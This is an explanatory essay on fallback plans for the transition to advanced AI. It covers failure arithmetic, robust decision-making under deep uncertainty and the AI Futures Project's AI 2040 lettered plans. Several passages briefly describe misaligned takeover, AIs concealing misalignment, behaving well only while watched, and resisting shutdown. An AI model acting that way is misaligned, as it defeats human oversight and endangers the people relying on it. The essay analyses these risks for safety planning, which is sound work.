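# Fallbacks and hedging in plans for the transition to advanced AI

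## What is a fallback, and what makes one real?

A transition plan is a published proposal for getting from today's AI to superintelligence, or to a lasting halt, without catastrophe. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Each proposal has a primary plan, the course of action its authors want the world to take first. A fallback is a course of action they prepare in case the primary plan fails or nobody adopts it.

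Nearly all of these proposals use a few other terms. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialized chips in large data centers, that developers use to train and run AI. A lead is the time by which the front-runner in AI is ahead of its nearest competitor. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability once AI does the research that improves AI. People who follow the field disagree about how fast that rise would be. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel debated the question with a researcher who thinks human-level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032. Patel's long-held intuition was that shortages of compute and of data from human experts would slow progress.

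Most of these authors fear misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take lasting control from people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, also lists the dangers of new weapons and of takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence. A plan that protects against one of these dangers may not protect against the others.

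Handoff is the point at which people let AI systems manage further AI development. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) describes the full version, in which AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, distinguishes two kinds of handoff. People hand off trust when they put AIs in a position to take over if the AIs chose to. They hand off decisions when, in practice, they approve whatever the AIs propose.

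The gap between the two matters for fallbacks. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo's group, the AIs pass the point of no return around September 2027. For months afterwards, executives and politicians keep arguing and giving orders, and the AIs keep obeying. A fallback started in those months would come too late, and the people starting it couldn't tell. One commenter on Kokotajlo's draft doubted that anyone will ever make a decision that feels like handing off trust. If so, the real deadline for using a fallback may pass without anyone noticing.

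People who write transition plans are fairly open about their odds. *AI 2040* (2026), the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown deal between the United States and China, is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the group's estimates are a 5 to 20% chance that something like the deal happens, and a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these give about a 4 to 17% chance that the deal happens and also averts catastrophe. The world might avoid catastrophe some other way in the remaining cases, but those cases make up most of the probability, and the primary plan offers nothing for them.

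Governments tend to handle that remainder badly. Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that US policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly did not plan for the hardest forms those forces could take. Policymakers then had to rework their strategies in a hurry.

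### Four kinds of hedge

"Backup plan" can mean several different arrangements, and they break for different reasons.

The most familiar kind is a fallback in sequence, where you try one thing and, if it fails, do another. Anthropic has proposed a procedure like this for aligning its models. Staff audit a model while they are building it. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the likely cause, rewind the training and try again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they "change plans". Rewinding only retries the primary plan, so the fallback is the change of plans, which depends on somebody noticing that the retries aren't working.

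Other safeguards run at the same time, so nobody has to switch them on. Engineers call this defense in depth. Google's April 2025 safety plan, as quoted in *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* (2026), has one line of defense meant to keep a model from pursuing misaligned goals and another meant to limit the harm if it does.

A reserve capability is a tool, legal power or team that people build in advance and use only in an emergency. It has no effect until someone follows a fallback that calls for it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a technical example. If AI systems turn out to resist shutdown, developers would be much better off if they already had a training method that makes such resistance less likely. Kokotajlo gave a physical example in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published. Compute would keep growing during an agreed slowdown,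 so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much of it. Kokotajlo therefore wants the parties to be able to destroy the data centers they build after signing.

Finally, a portfolio is a set of strategies that one or many actors pursue at once. When many actors divide the strategies among themselves, no one needs to be in charge. Dung and Mai come close to recommending a portfolio. They expect private AI companies to avoid safety methods that greatly reduce performance, and suggest that publicly funded programs pursue those methods while the companies work on combining methods that reduce it less.

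Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early case for a portfolio approach in 2023 by contrasting a plan with a playbook. You need a plan when you will almost certainly fail by default and must hit several targets to succeed, as when starting a company. Karnofsky did not think AI risk was like that, and saw a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even with very little further effort. Karnofsky therefore favored a set of plays, each useful alone: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful but careful AI companies, and information security. People would try a number of them and do more of what worked. Karnofsky described how a big enough success in any of the first three could put the world in a very good position even if the others went poorly, but this was mostly not true of information security.

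*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* raises the same worry about single plans. It counts eight conditions that must all hold for Google's plan to work. If each had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, the plan would have about a 43% chance of succeeding. The post instead recommends actions X, Y and Z that rest on different conditions, so that Y still works if X's condition doesn't hold, and Z still works if neither X's nor Y's does.

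As Karnofsky acknowledged, how convincing this is depends on the starting odds. People who think catastrophe is nearly certain by default want something more like a plan. Whatever the odds, the playbook's rule to "do more of what's working" can guide switching only if people can see what is working, and in alignment they often can't. A misaligned but capable system might behave well because it is waiting for a chance to act differently.

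### Five tests for a fallback

It costs nothing to write "if this fails, we will pause". Whether a sentence like that amounts to a fallback depends on five things.

1. Do the authors name the failure? "If things go badly" picks out no event that anyone could prepare for.
2. Do they state a trigger, meaning an observable condition that starts the prepared action once it is met? Anthropic's "repeatedly failing in consistent ways" is halfway there. A number of failed attempts would finish the job.
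3. Do they say who may pull it? Without an answer, the first days of the emergency go to settling one.
4. Does the needed capability exist already? If the fallback is to shut down data centers, somebody must know where they are and have the power to close them.
5. Has anyone rehearsed the switch? A drill is the cheapest way to find out that an earlier answer was wrong.

Engineers who design standby equipment worry about similar problems. *Redundancy, Spares and Repairs*, a set of university course notes on fault-tolerant computing, lists several ways a backup can fail. The detector may miss the fault, the switch to the spare may take so long that the whole system fails first, or the spare may have broken while unused. Passing the five tests guards against these failures, but not against another on the list, in which a single cause, such as high temperature, disables the main unit and the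 spare together. A fallback can therefore pass all five tests and still fail for the same reason as the primary plan.

### The arithmetic of a single fallback

Let p be the chance that the primary plan works. It fails with chance 1 − p. Let d be the chance that, given a failure, people notice it in time to do something else. Let r be the chance that the fallback works, given that the primary plan has failed and people have noticed. There are two routes to success, and they cannot both happen, so their chances add:

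overall success = p + (1 − p) × d × r

If p = 0.6, d = 0.5 and r = 0.4 (illustrative numbers only), the fallback adds (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08, which raises the overall probability of success from 0.6 to 0.68.

The fallback adds 0.08 to the chance of success, bringing it to 0.68. Treating the two plans as independent, each with a 60% chance of working, would give 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, so the fallback would seem to add 0.24, three times as much. Half of the difference between 0.84 and 0.68 comes from d. The other half comes from r, which is easy to miss because a fallback can have a 60% chance of working when considered alone but only a 40% chance when it is needed.

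For example, suppose there is a two-thirds chance that alignment is easy, in which case either plan would work 80% of the time, and a one-third chance that it is hard, in which case either would work 20% of the time. Each plan alone then has a 60% chance of working. If the primary plan fails, the probability that alignment is hard rises to two-thirds by Bayes' rule, because failure is much more common when alignment is hard. The fallback's chance of working therefore falls from 60% to 40% (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.4), even though the fallback itself has not changed.

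This effect is well known in engineering. *Redundancy, Spares and Repairs* gives the example of two communication channels that each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, at least one channel works 99.99% of the time. If atmospheric interference means that when one channel fails there is a 25% chance the other is down too, that drops to 99.75%, and adding the second channel cuts the failure rate by a factor of 4 rather than 100. Building components separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested separately written versions of a program and found that more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concludes that failures with a common cause contribute significantly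 to safety systems being unavailable at commercial nuclear plants.

The best evidence about AI is more limited. Dung and Mai point out that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail once in ten billion times if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. They checked seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three methods that are easy to adopt (training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one) shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven methods were vulnerable to models generalizing dangerously from their alignment training. These findings are the two researchers' exploratory judgments rather than measurements, but they still count heavily against plans whose second choice is another method from the same family.

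Control engineers use the term "coverage" for the chance that a system recovers, given that a fault has occurred. In the formula above, coverage is d × r. Wu found in *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems* that imperfect coverage dominated the reliability of a flight control system. Cutting one group of redundant units from four to three made the aircraft slightly safer, because each extra unit can fail, and every failure is another chance for the system to mishandle the recovery.

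According to *Redundancy, Spares and Repairs*, a typical diagnostic program catches 80 to 90% of faults. Whether people could detect AI failures as reliably depends on the kind of failure. If governments never sign a treaty, everyone can see it, and d is close to 1. A model that hides its aims is harder to detect. Rodriguez and Cox quote Kokotajlo's warning that some failures may become obvious only after it is too late, because a misaligned system that understands its situation has reason to conceal its misalignment.

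People who notice a reason to stop may still carry on. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that pursuing the AI 2040 deal might turn up evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down altogether, but that people would be more likely to push on regardless. That reluctance to stop lowers r in the formula, however good the fallback seems.

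With the illustrative numbers, raising p by 0.1 raises the overall chance of success by 0.08, while raising d or r by the same amount raises it by only 0.016 or 0.02, respectively. Authors whose plan really has a 60% chance of working should therefore mostly improve that plan, unless the fallback is much easier to improve. The fallback also justifies only a modest sacrifice before having none would be better. But few authors claim odds that high. At p = 0.2, with d and r unchanged, the same fallback raises the overall chance of success from 0.20 to 0.36.

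## How can anyone choose a plan without agreed probabilities?

The formula for a single fallback needs three probabilities, and informed people would estimate them very differently for almost any transition plan. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call this situation deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American policy research organization RAND. Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how to value them.

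AI strategy involves all three kinds of disagreement. People disagree about how the system works, including whether shortages of compute and data would slow an intelligence explosion. Karnofsky and the people who expect catastrophe by default are far apart on probabilities, and there are no past transitions to base estimates on. People also disagree about values, such as how long a delay to AI's benefits they would accept for a lower risk, and whether permanent rule by a few humans would be nearly as bad as misaligned takeover.

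*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of methods for deep uncertainty, describes a scale of uncertainty that W. E. Walker and colleagues proposed. At the first level, people can attach sound probabilities to outcomes, as an insurer can with house fires. At the second, they can list the outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. At the third, they lack a good basis even for the list, and at the deepest level they don't know what they are missing. How hard alignment will be probably belongs on the second level. What a superintelligence could do with a year's head start looks more like the third.

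The textbook method is to agree on the probabilities and then calculate which plan does best. Under deep uncertainty, the parties may never agree on them. If one side imposes its forecast, the resulting plan may work only when that forecast is right. Lempert (2025) adds in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that advice built on predictions can undermine trust in these conditions.

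### Testing plans before arguing about likelihoods

In robust decision-making, a method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out, analysts start with the plans rather than the probabilities. They find the conditions under which each plan fails, and leave the argument about likelihood until late in the process.

Analysts first list the available actions, the uncertainties nobody controls, the possible relationships between actions and results, and the measures, possibly different ones, that the parties will use to judge those results. A computer then runs every plan through hundreds to millions of futures, each time calculating what would happen if one particular guess about the world were right. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some implausible futures than leave out one that matters, because analysts can't learn anything from a future they never ran, whereas they can later remove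 an implausible one if it turns out to drive the result.

Next they look for failures, usually by calculating regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future:

regret of plan j in future f = (best result any plan achieves in f) − (result of j in f)

The computer searches for futures in which a promising plan has high regret, and the analysts work out what those futures have in common. They change the plan to do better in those futures and run the analysis again. They want a robust plan, which has small regret across a wide range of futures and by several measures of success.

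In the 2003 study, the three researchers demonstrated the method on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century. They first tried fixed policies, from staying the course to a crash effort, and found that none was robust. They then tried a policy that responded to events in order to meet an environmental milestone, and looked for the future in which it did worst. This led them to Safety Valve, a version that sets ten-year milestones and adjusts policy every year to reach them, within limits on cost. Safety Valve did well compared with the alternatives under four different value systems. The team also tested it against surprises invented by colleagues standing in for the interested parties. It was still inadequate in a few futures, and the study ends by describing the bet a government would make by ignoring them.

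Planners can reintroduce probabilities once they have narrowed the uncertainties to the few that matter most. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an earlier study, by Robalino and Lempert, that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 simulated futures. The researchers identified the five most important uncertainties, then mapped which policy did best at different probabilities of high damage from climate change and of the economy departing from textbook assumptions about learning and economies of scale. The combined policy did best wherever both probabilities were moderate or large. Two ministers with quite different forecasts could use such a map to find that they favor the same policy.

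### Three related methods

Assumption-based planning is older and doesn't need a computer. James Dewar and colleagues developed it at RAND, and the US Army has used it. Planners mark the load-bearing assumptions in a written plan, which are the ones that would make the plan fail if they proved false. Then they prepare shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which limit the damage if it doesn't. They also choose signposts, which are warning signs that an assumption is failing.

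A plan in which the front-runner uses its lead to do safety work assumes that there will be a lead. Better security against theft of the front-runner's models would be a shaping action, a draft agreement with the runner-up would be a hedging action, and the estimated gap between the two developers would be a signpost. This is probably the most useful of these methods for a reader of transition plans, because anyone can apply it to a published plan in an afternoon.

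Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published in 2013, grew out of water management. Planners work out under what conditions each measure would stop being good enough, and which other measures would still be available then. They draw the result like a subway map, with measures as lines. For example, a city can raise its dikes until the sea reaches a certain level, and then it has to switch to another measure. Some measures are available only if the city bought the land for them years earlier. An AI version would show which early choices rule out later options, such as shutting down data centers.

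A decision-maker using info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and works out how wrong it could be before a plan would stop giving an acceptable result. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call the underlying rule robust satisficing. The decision-maker chooses what outcome counts as good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

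### An invented example

The numbers below are made up to show how the rules differ. They cover three plans (develop AI fast, develop it slowly, or halt) in three possible worlds, where alignment is easy, medium or hard. Each number is the percentage chance of a good outcome.

| Plan | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90 | 40 | 5 |
| Slow | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Halt | 45 | 45 | 40 |

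One planner thinks the three worlds have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected value of going fast is 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 5 = 71.5. The expected value is 70 for going slow and 44.5 for halting, so this planner goes fast. A second planner compares only the worst result for each plan, a rule called maximin. The worst result is 5 for going fast, 20 for going slow and 40 for halting, so the second planner halts.

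A third planner uses minimax regret, a rule that Lempert and colleagues trace to the statistician L. J. Savage. The planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a plan falls short of the best available result in a given world. The best available results in the three worlds are 90, 60 and 40. Going fast falls short by 35 points if alignment is hard, and halting falls short by 45 if it is easy. Going slow never falls short by more than 20, so the third planner goes slow and, like the other two, has made no arithmetic mistake.

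Under an adaptive plan, people go slow, watch for signs that alignment is hard, and halt if they appear. Its chances are 78% in the easy world, 58% in the medium one and 32% in the hard one. These numbers follow if people recognize a hard world in time in 60% of cases (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 32), and halt by mistake about 6% of the time in the easy world and 13% of the time in the medium one. The next table gives each plan's regret in each world and its score under the three rules.

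| Plan | Regret if easy | Regret if medium | Regret if hard | Largest regret | Worst result | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 20 | 35 | 35 | 5 | **71.5** |
| Slow | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 70.0 |
| Halt | 45 | 15 | 0 | 45 | **40** | 44.5 |
| Adaptive | 12 | 2 | 8 | **12** | 32 | 69.4 |

The adaptive plan isn't the best in any of the three worlds, but its largest regret is only 12, and the third planner switches to it. The other two planners keep their original choices. For the first planner, going fast is still ahead by 2.1 points.

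A small change in the probabilities would eliminate that lead, though. If the medium world stays at 20% and probability shifts from easy to hard, going fast has the highest expected value only until the chance of a hard world reaches about 15%. The adaptive plan does best from there to about 71%, and halting does best above that. The first planner put the chance of a hard world at 10%, but at 16% the adaptive plan would be the better choice. Few people who have tried to estimate the difficulty of alignment would claim to be precise enough to tell 10% from 16%.

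Ben-Haim's question leads to a similar answer. Applied to the same estimate, it asks how many percentage points could move from easy to hard before a plan's overall chance of success drops below 50%. Going fast tolerates an error of 25 points, going slow 33 and the adaptive plan 42, while halting never reaches 50%. But much of the decision depends on the chance of success the planner requires. If 40% is enough, halting qualifies however wrong the estimate is, and if the planner requires at least 71%, only going fast qualifies.

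The adaptive plan also depends heavily on the 60% chance that people recognize the hard world in time. This corresponds to d, the chance of noticing a failure in time, in the formula for a single fallback. If people never recognized the hard world in time, the adaptive plan would do no better than going slow in that world and slightly worse in the other two.

### Has anyone done this for AI?

Nobody appears to have published a full robust decision-making analysis of a plan for the transition to advanced AI. The nearest finished study is about self-driving cars. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, uses a model to compare 500 scenarios of how the cars might arrive, spread and improve. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports their finding that allowing the cars on the roads when they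 are slightly better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. RAND's public tool *Enemy of Good* (2017) lets users build their own scenarios and see the resulting deaths.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to superintelligence. Car crashes happen one at a time, everyone can count them, and engineers can improve the cars between crashes. Early deployment looks good in the model largely because it lets the cars improve sooner, but after a misaligned takeover nobody could make such improvements.

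*Rebooting AI Governance* proposes applying these methods to AI policy. It suggests simulating governments, companies, civil society groups and users as separate agents, each with its own rules of behavior, and then searching for policies that hold up across tens of thousands of scenarios. One of its two sketched examples is existential risk, where the scenarios would range from superintelligence arriving quickly without safeguards to international cooperation with strict rules. The paper describes this sketch as very rough and preliminary, and the sketch has no results.

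Scenario writing is more common. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios with two endings each, so that policymakers can stress-test their policies. The scenarios differ in whether AI research by AIs speeds up progress and in whether one actor or many control AI. They cover more possibilities than a single forecast does, but the reader has to estimate informally how a policy would fare, and many possible futures fall between the ten endings. Scenarios written by hand also go out of date. The one called Plateau has progress levelling off by late 2026, which didn't happen, so anyone using the set now should drop that scenario or give it a later date.

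In RAND's crisis exercises, human players rehearse decisions, but the exercises don't score plans across many futures. Rich Girven describes their aim as preparedness, not prediction. Others have borrowed the vocabulary. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) records a meeting at which members of Congress and outside experts discussed "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps worth taking in any plausible future. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public governance cannot depend on one forecast of progress through 2030. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) cites deep uncertainty as a reason regulators should be able to act early, scale up and respond quickly to change. All of this is sensible, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two particular plans.

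### The case for expected value

Many philosophers and economists see no need for an alternative to expected value, even without agreed probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that the evidence on climate change does not settle the probabilities but still advises using expected value and doing "your best with probabilities and values". Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty as probabilities, can add that people's choices imply probabilities even when they don't state any. In the invented example, with the medium world at 20%, a planner who prefers going slow to going fast is acting like someone who puts the chance of a hard world above 16%. It might be better to state that estimate openly so that others can dispute it.

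The main reply, which Mogensen and Thorstad find throughout the literature on robust decision-making, is that a plan can be best under someone's best guess but disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Going fast, for example, has the highest expected value when the probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, but it gives only a 5% chance of a good outcome if alignment is hard. Someone who could as easily have chosen 50% as 70% has good reason to give up two points of expected value to avoid that risk.

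A sharper Bayesian objection is that robustness assumes probabilities without stating them. Choosing the plan that is good enough in the largest share of futures is the same as giving every future an equal probability and maximizing the chance of a good enough result. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this equivalence in 1972, in a founding paper on robustness. Because every future gets equal weight, the choice of plan depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. If a team splits the hard world into three versions and leaves the easy world whole, it triples the hard world's weight relative to the easy world's.

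Martin Starr's domain criterion, one of the inspirations for robust decision-making, considers every possible assignment of probabilities and picks the plan that is best under the largest share of them. In the invented example, the adaptive plan has the highest expected value under about 62% of all possible assignments, against 19% for going slow, 11% for going fast and 7% for halting. But this method still relies on an assumption about probabilities, because it treats every assignment as equally likely, and a Bayesian will ask what justifies that.

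Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the objection may be answerable. One partial answer is that much of robust decision-making doesn't involve counting futures. An analyst can report a future in which a plan fails without knowing how likely that future is. The parties need a probability only when they decide whether to act on the report, and a rough one may be enough. Maximin and minimax regret also don't count futures, so splitting the hard world into three identical versions changes nothing under those rules.

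Those rules do depend on which futures are on the list. Suppose the example had a fourth world, in which a reckless rival gets to superintelligence first unless the front-runner hurries. If the chances of a good outcome there were 30 for fast, 10 for slow, 5 for halt and 8 for adaptive, the adaptive plan's largest regret would rise from 12 to 22, and going slow would have the smallest, at 20. Going slow would also have the best worst result, so the planner who was going to halt would go slow instead. Putting a future on the list therefore means judging that its probability is not negligible. This is a much weaker probability judgment than 70, 20 and 10, and people who would never agree on those three numbers can often agree on which futures to take seriously.

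The same example shows how a single bad case can determine which plan is chosen. According to Lempert and colleagues, Savage knew about this defect in minimax regret and described several others. The rule can be too sensitive to very unlikely disasters. When a group uses it, an opinion counts the same whether one person holds it or a thousand do, and participants can get their way by lying about the weights they give to different futures. Mogensen and Thorstad find a related fault in cautious rules that use a range of probabilities, because the most pessimistic probabilities in the range determine the choice.

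Lempert and colleagues try to avoid this by looking for small regret over a wide range of futures, rather than the smallest possible maximum regret. If a regret of 15 points counts as small, going slow passes in two of the original three worlds and the adaptive plan passes in all three, and no single world can rule out a plan. But this method counts futures again, so robust decision-making can weaken one objection only by strengthening the other, and its users have to decide which they mind less. For AI, letting the worst cases dominate is probably the smaller fault, because that objection is strongest when disaster is very unlikely, and the AI 2040 group's own estimate is that catastrophe is not that unlikely.

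Not everyone should want robustness. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that some people, such as entrepreneurs seeking great wealth, see missing a brief opportunity as the real failure and care most about the few futures with enormous gains. Some advocates of fast AI development reason this way. They can use the regret table to see what they are risking, but it can't establish that their values are wrong.

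The most serious objection to these methods is that the models of AI progress are weak. In the carbon tax study, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, data and theory limited what the researchers could assume. They could set the preindustrial concentration of carbon dioxide at 280 parts per million and keep the response of economic growth to energy costs between 0 and 0.1. Nobody can set comparable limits on how well today's alignment methods will work on systems far more capable than people. The 90, 40 and 5 in the invented example would be guesses in a real analysis too, and running them ten thousand times wouldn't make them more accurate.

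Defenders reply that the models are meant to explore, not to predict. Analysts can vary the structure of the model as well as the numbers in it, and Lempert and colleagues say the greatest danger is a set of futures that isn't varied enough. This is a fair answer for uncertainties that somebody has thought of. But if the modelers leave out the possibility that an AI system behaves well only while it is being watched, running the model more times won't reveal it. Expected-value calculations have the same gap, and it is harder to notice there because the result is a single figure.

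There is also little evidence that robust decision-making leads to better results in the long run. Mogensen and Thorstad note that existing evaluations cover how people use the tools and what they think of them, because the results of the decisions take decades to appear. They add that evidence on the long-term results of rival methods is just as limited.

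## What does AI 2040 offer if its preferred plan is not followed?

The invented table of plans and worlds has a rough real counterpart in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story about how the world might reach superintelligence safely. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A and contrasts it with other courses the United States could take, each with its own letter and short story. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimated how most of these would turn out.

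### The lettered plans

In AI 2040, the United States makes its choice in 2029, after an election largely about AI. If it did nothing, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030.

Under Plan A, as Hamamoto (2026) summarizes it in *What Is AI 2040?*, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other. In the first year, the owners of large data centers and chip factories declare what they have bought and sold, and everyone stops training new models. By the end of that year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Research resumes in 2030, but in public, so that companies in many countries can catch up with the leaders. In 2035, when AIs match the top human experts in every field, developers pause again to work on alignment. They start moving carefully toward superintelligence in 2040. Thomas Larsen, the lead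 author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

Plan A includes some provision for its own failure. According to 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. If the deal collapses, the rivals can destroy each other's new data centers. Ryan Greenblatt, another of the six, says in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that even a partial or badly executed version would be good, because verification and transparency help a lot by themselves. But all of this depends on reaching some kind of deal first.

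Plan B is to sabotage China's AI program and use the extra lead to work on safety. In the story, Washington merges the leading American labs into one project under the president's control and refuses to admit foreign inspectors. Cyberattacks escalate to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president's advisers are offering a choice between handing off to the AIs and moving toward war.

In Plan C, "burn the lead", the leading American company uses part of its lead to work on safety. It reluctantly pauses just before full automation, but competitors catch up. The companies then tell the president that they can put 20% of their compute into safety research and still move faster than China. Lifland distinguishes a variant, C+, in which domestic regulation slows development by at least two months.

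AI 2040's Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety. Plan S is an indefinite halt in which existing models keep running, but governments ban research into better algorithms and check that nobody is using the world's AI chips for large training runs.

### Lifland's estimates

Lifland's comparison is in *Comparing Possible Plans*, a supplement to the scenario. Hamamoto reports the figures below. Takeoff here means the time from an AI that can automate coding to one that could take over.

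| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | about 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulate at home | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

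The last column shows the range across five of the authors. The other columns show Lifland's medians across different ways of carrying out each plan, starting in early 2029. Lifland did not score Plan S, has little confidence in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D.

Much of the difference comes from how much safety work people could do before AIs become dangerous. Lifland estimates that Plan D would allow 200 researcher-years of this work and Plan A would allow a million. Safety researchers could use 500,000 H100-years of compute (an H100 is an Nvidia AI chip) under Plan D and 100 billion under Plan A.

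The authors disagree widely about what happens without a deal. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding misaligned takeover at 10% and Greenblatt puts it at 55%. The authors' individual estimates for Plan A range only from 70% to 81%. Greenblatt therefore expects Plan A to improve the odds by at least 15 points over Plan D, and Kokotajlo by at least 60. Robust decision-making favors options like this, which look better under each set of estimates, though six people who spent a year writing Plan A together are a narrow sample.

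The supplement gives Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening, while the 80,000 Hours interview gives a range of 5 to 20%. Most of the difference probably comes from wording. The interview's range covers Plan A "or something like it", while the supplement defines Plan A as a verified international slowdown with total research transparency. A deal that kept research secret could therefore count toward the interview's range but not the supplement's.

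The estimates of risk under Plan A also differ. Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, but the supplement's figures imply a 19 to 30% chance of misaligned takeover. Perhaps Kokotajlo was imagining a better-executed version of the plan, or was not counting takeovers that leave people alive. The supplement's figures imply a chance of about 2 to 12% that Plan A happens and avoids takeover, somewhat lower than the 4 to 17% from the interview's figures.

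If each plan's chance of happening is the midpoint of its range in AI 2040, Plan A contributes about 6.5 percentage points (9% × 72%) to the overall chance of avoiding takeover. Plans B, C+, C and D together contribute about 28.5 points, or about four-fifths of the total. Plan D alone contributes more than Plan A because it is so much more likely to happen.

Plan A is still worth pursuing. Shifting 10 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding takeover by 4.7 points, while shifting them to C+ would raise it by 2. Someone who cares only about avoiding takeover should work on C+ if that shift is more than about 2.4 times as easy to bring about, or if getting C+ first makes Plan A more likely.

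### Are the letters fallbacks or forecasts?

AI 2040's alternatives to its preferred plan are partly fallbacks and partly descriptions of what might happen instead. The AI Futures Project introduces these alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S, as the main ways the United States could respond "(or not)". Plan D is a case of not responding, so nobody would prepare it as a fallback. Kokotajlo says the D stands for "do nothing" or "default", and all five authors who gave odds think it is the most likely course.

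Greenblatt had used similar letters in 2025 to sort plans by how much governments and companies were willing to do, from strong international cooperation down to almost no effort. Each of those plans is advice for a given level of political will. If there is only enough will for Plan C, you try to carry out Plan C well, whether or not anyone has attempted Plan A.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a government could start with Plan B, C or D, or try to negotiate first and keep one of them as a backup. The three short stories follow the second approach. Talks fail in each because the United States won't let China verify American compliance, and China won't accept a deal without verification.

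AI 2040 develops these backups much less than Plan A. It argues that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. Plan A has been through that exercise, but the fallbacks haven't yet passed it. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post, the short stories' author acknowledged that they are less detailed and end without a definite outcome. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, sensibly calls for full scenarios of competing proposals, especially those that might be as good as Plan A.

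A clear order of preference came only in December, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, responded with the group's preferred sequence:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious.
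2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, along the lines of Plan A or Plan S.
3. If the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race whatever happens, resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down. This is Plan B.

In Lifland's sequence, Plan B is a fallback for when talks have failed and China is set on racing. The stories in AI 2040 meet only the first condition, because the talks fail over an American refusal. Lifland's sequence doesn't specify what to do in that case. The obvious answer is to go back and offer verification, but a government that had already refused might prefer to declare that China was never serious.

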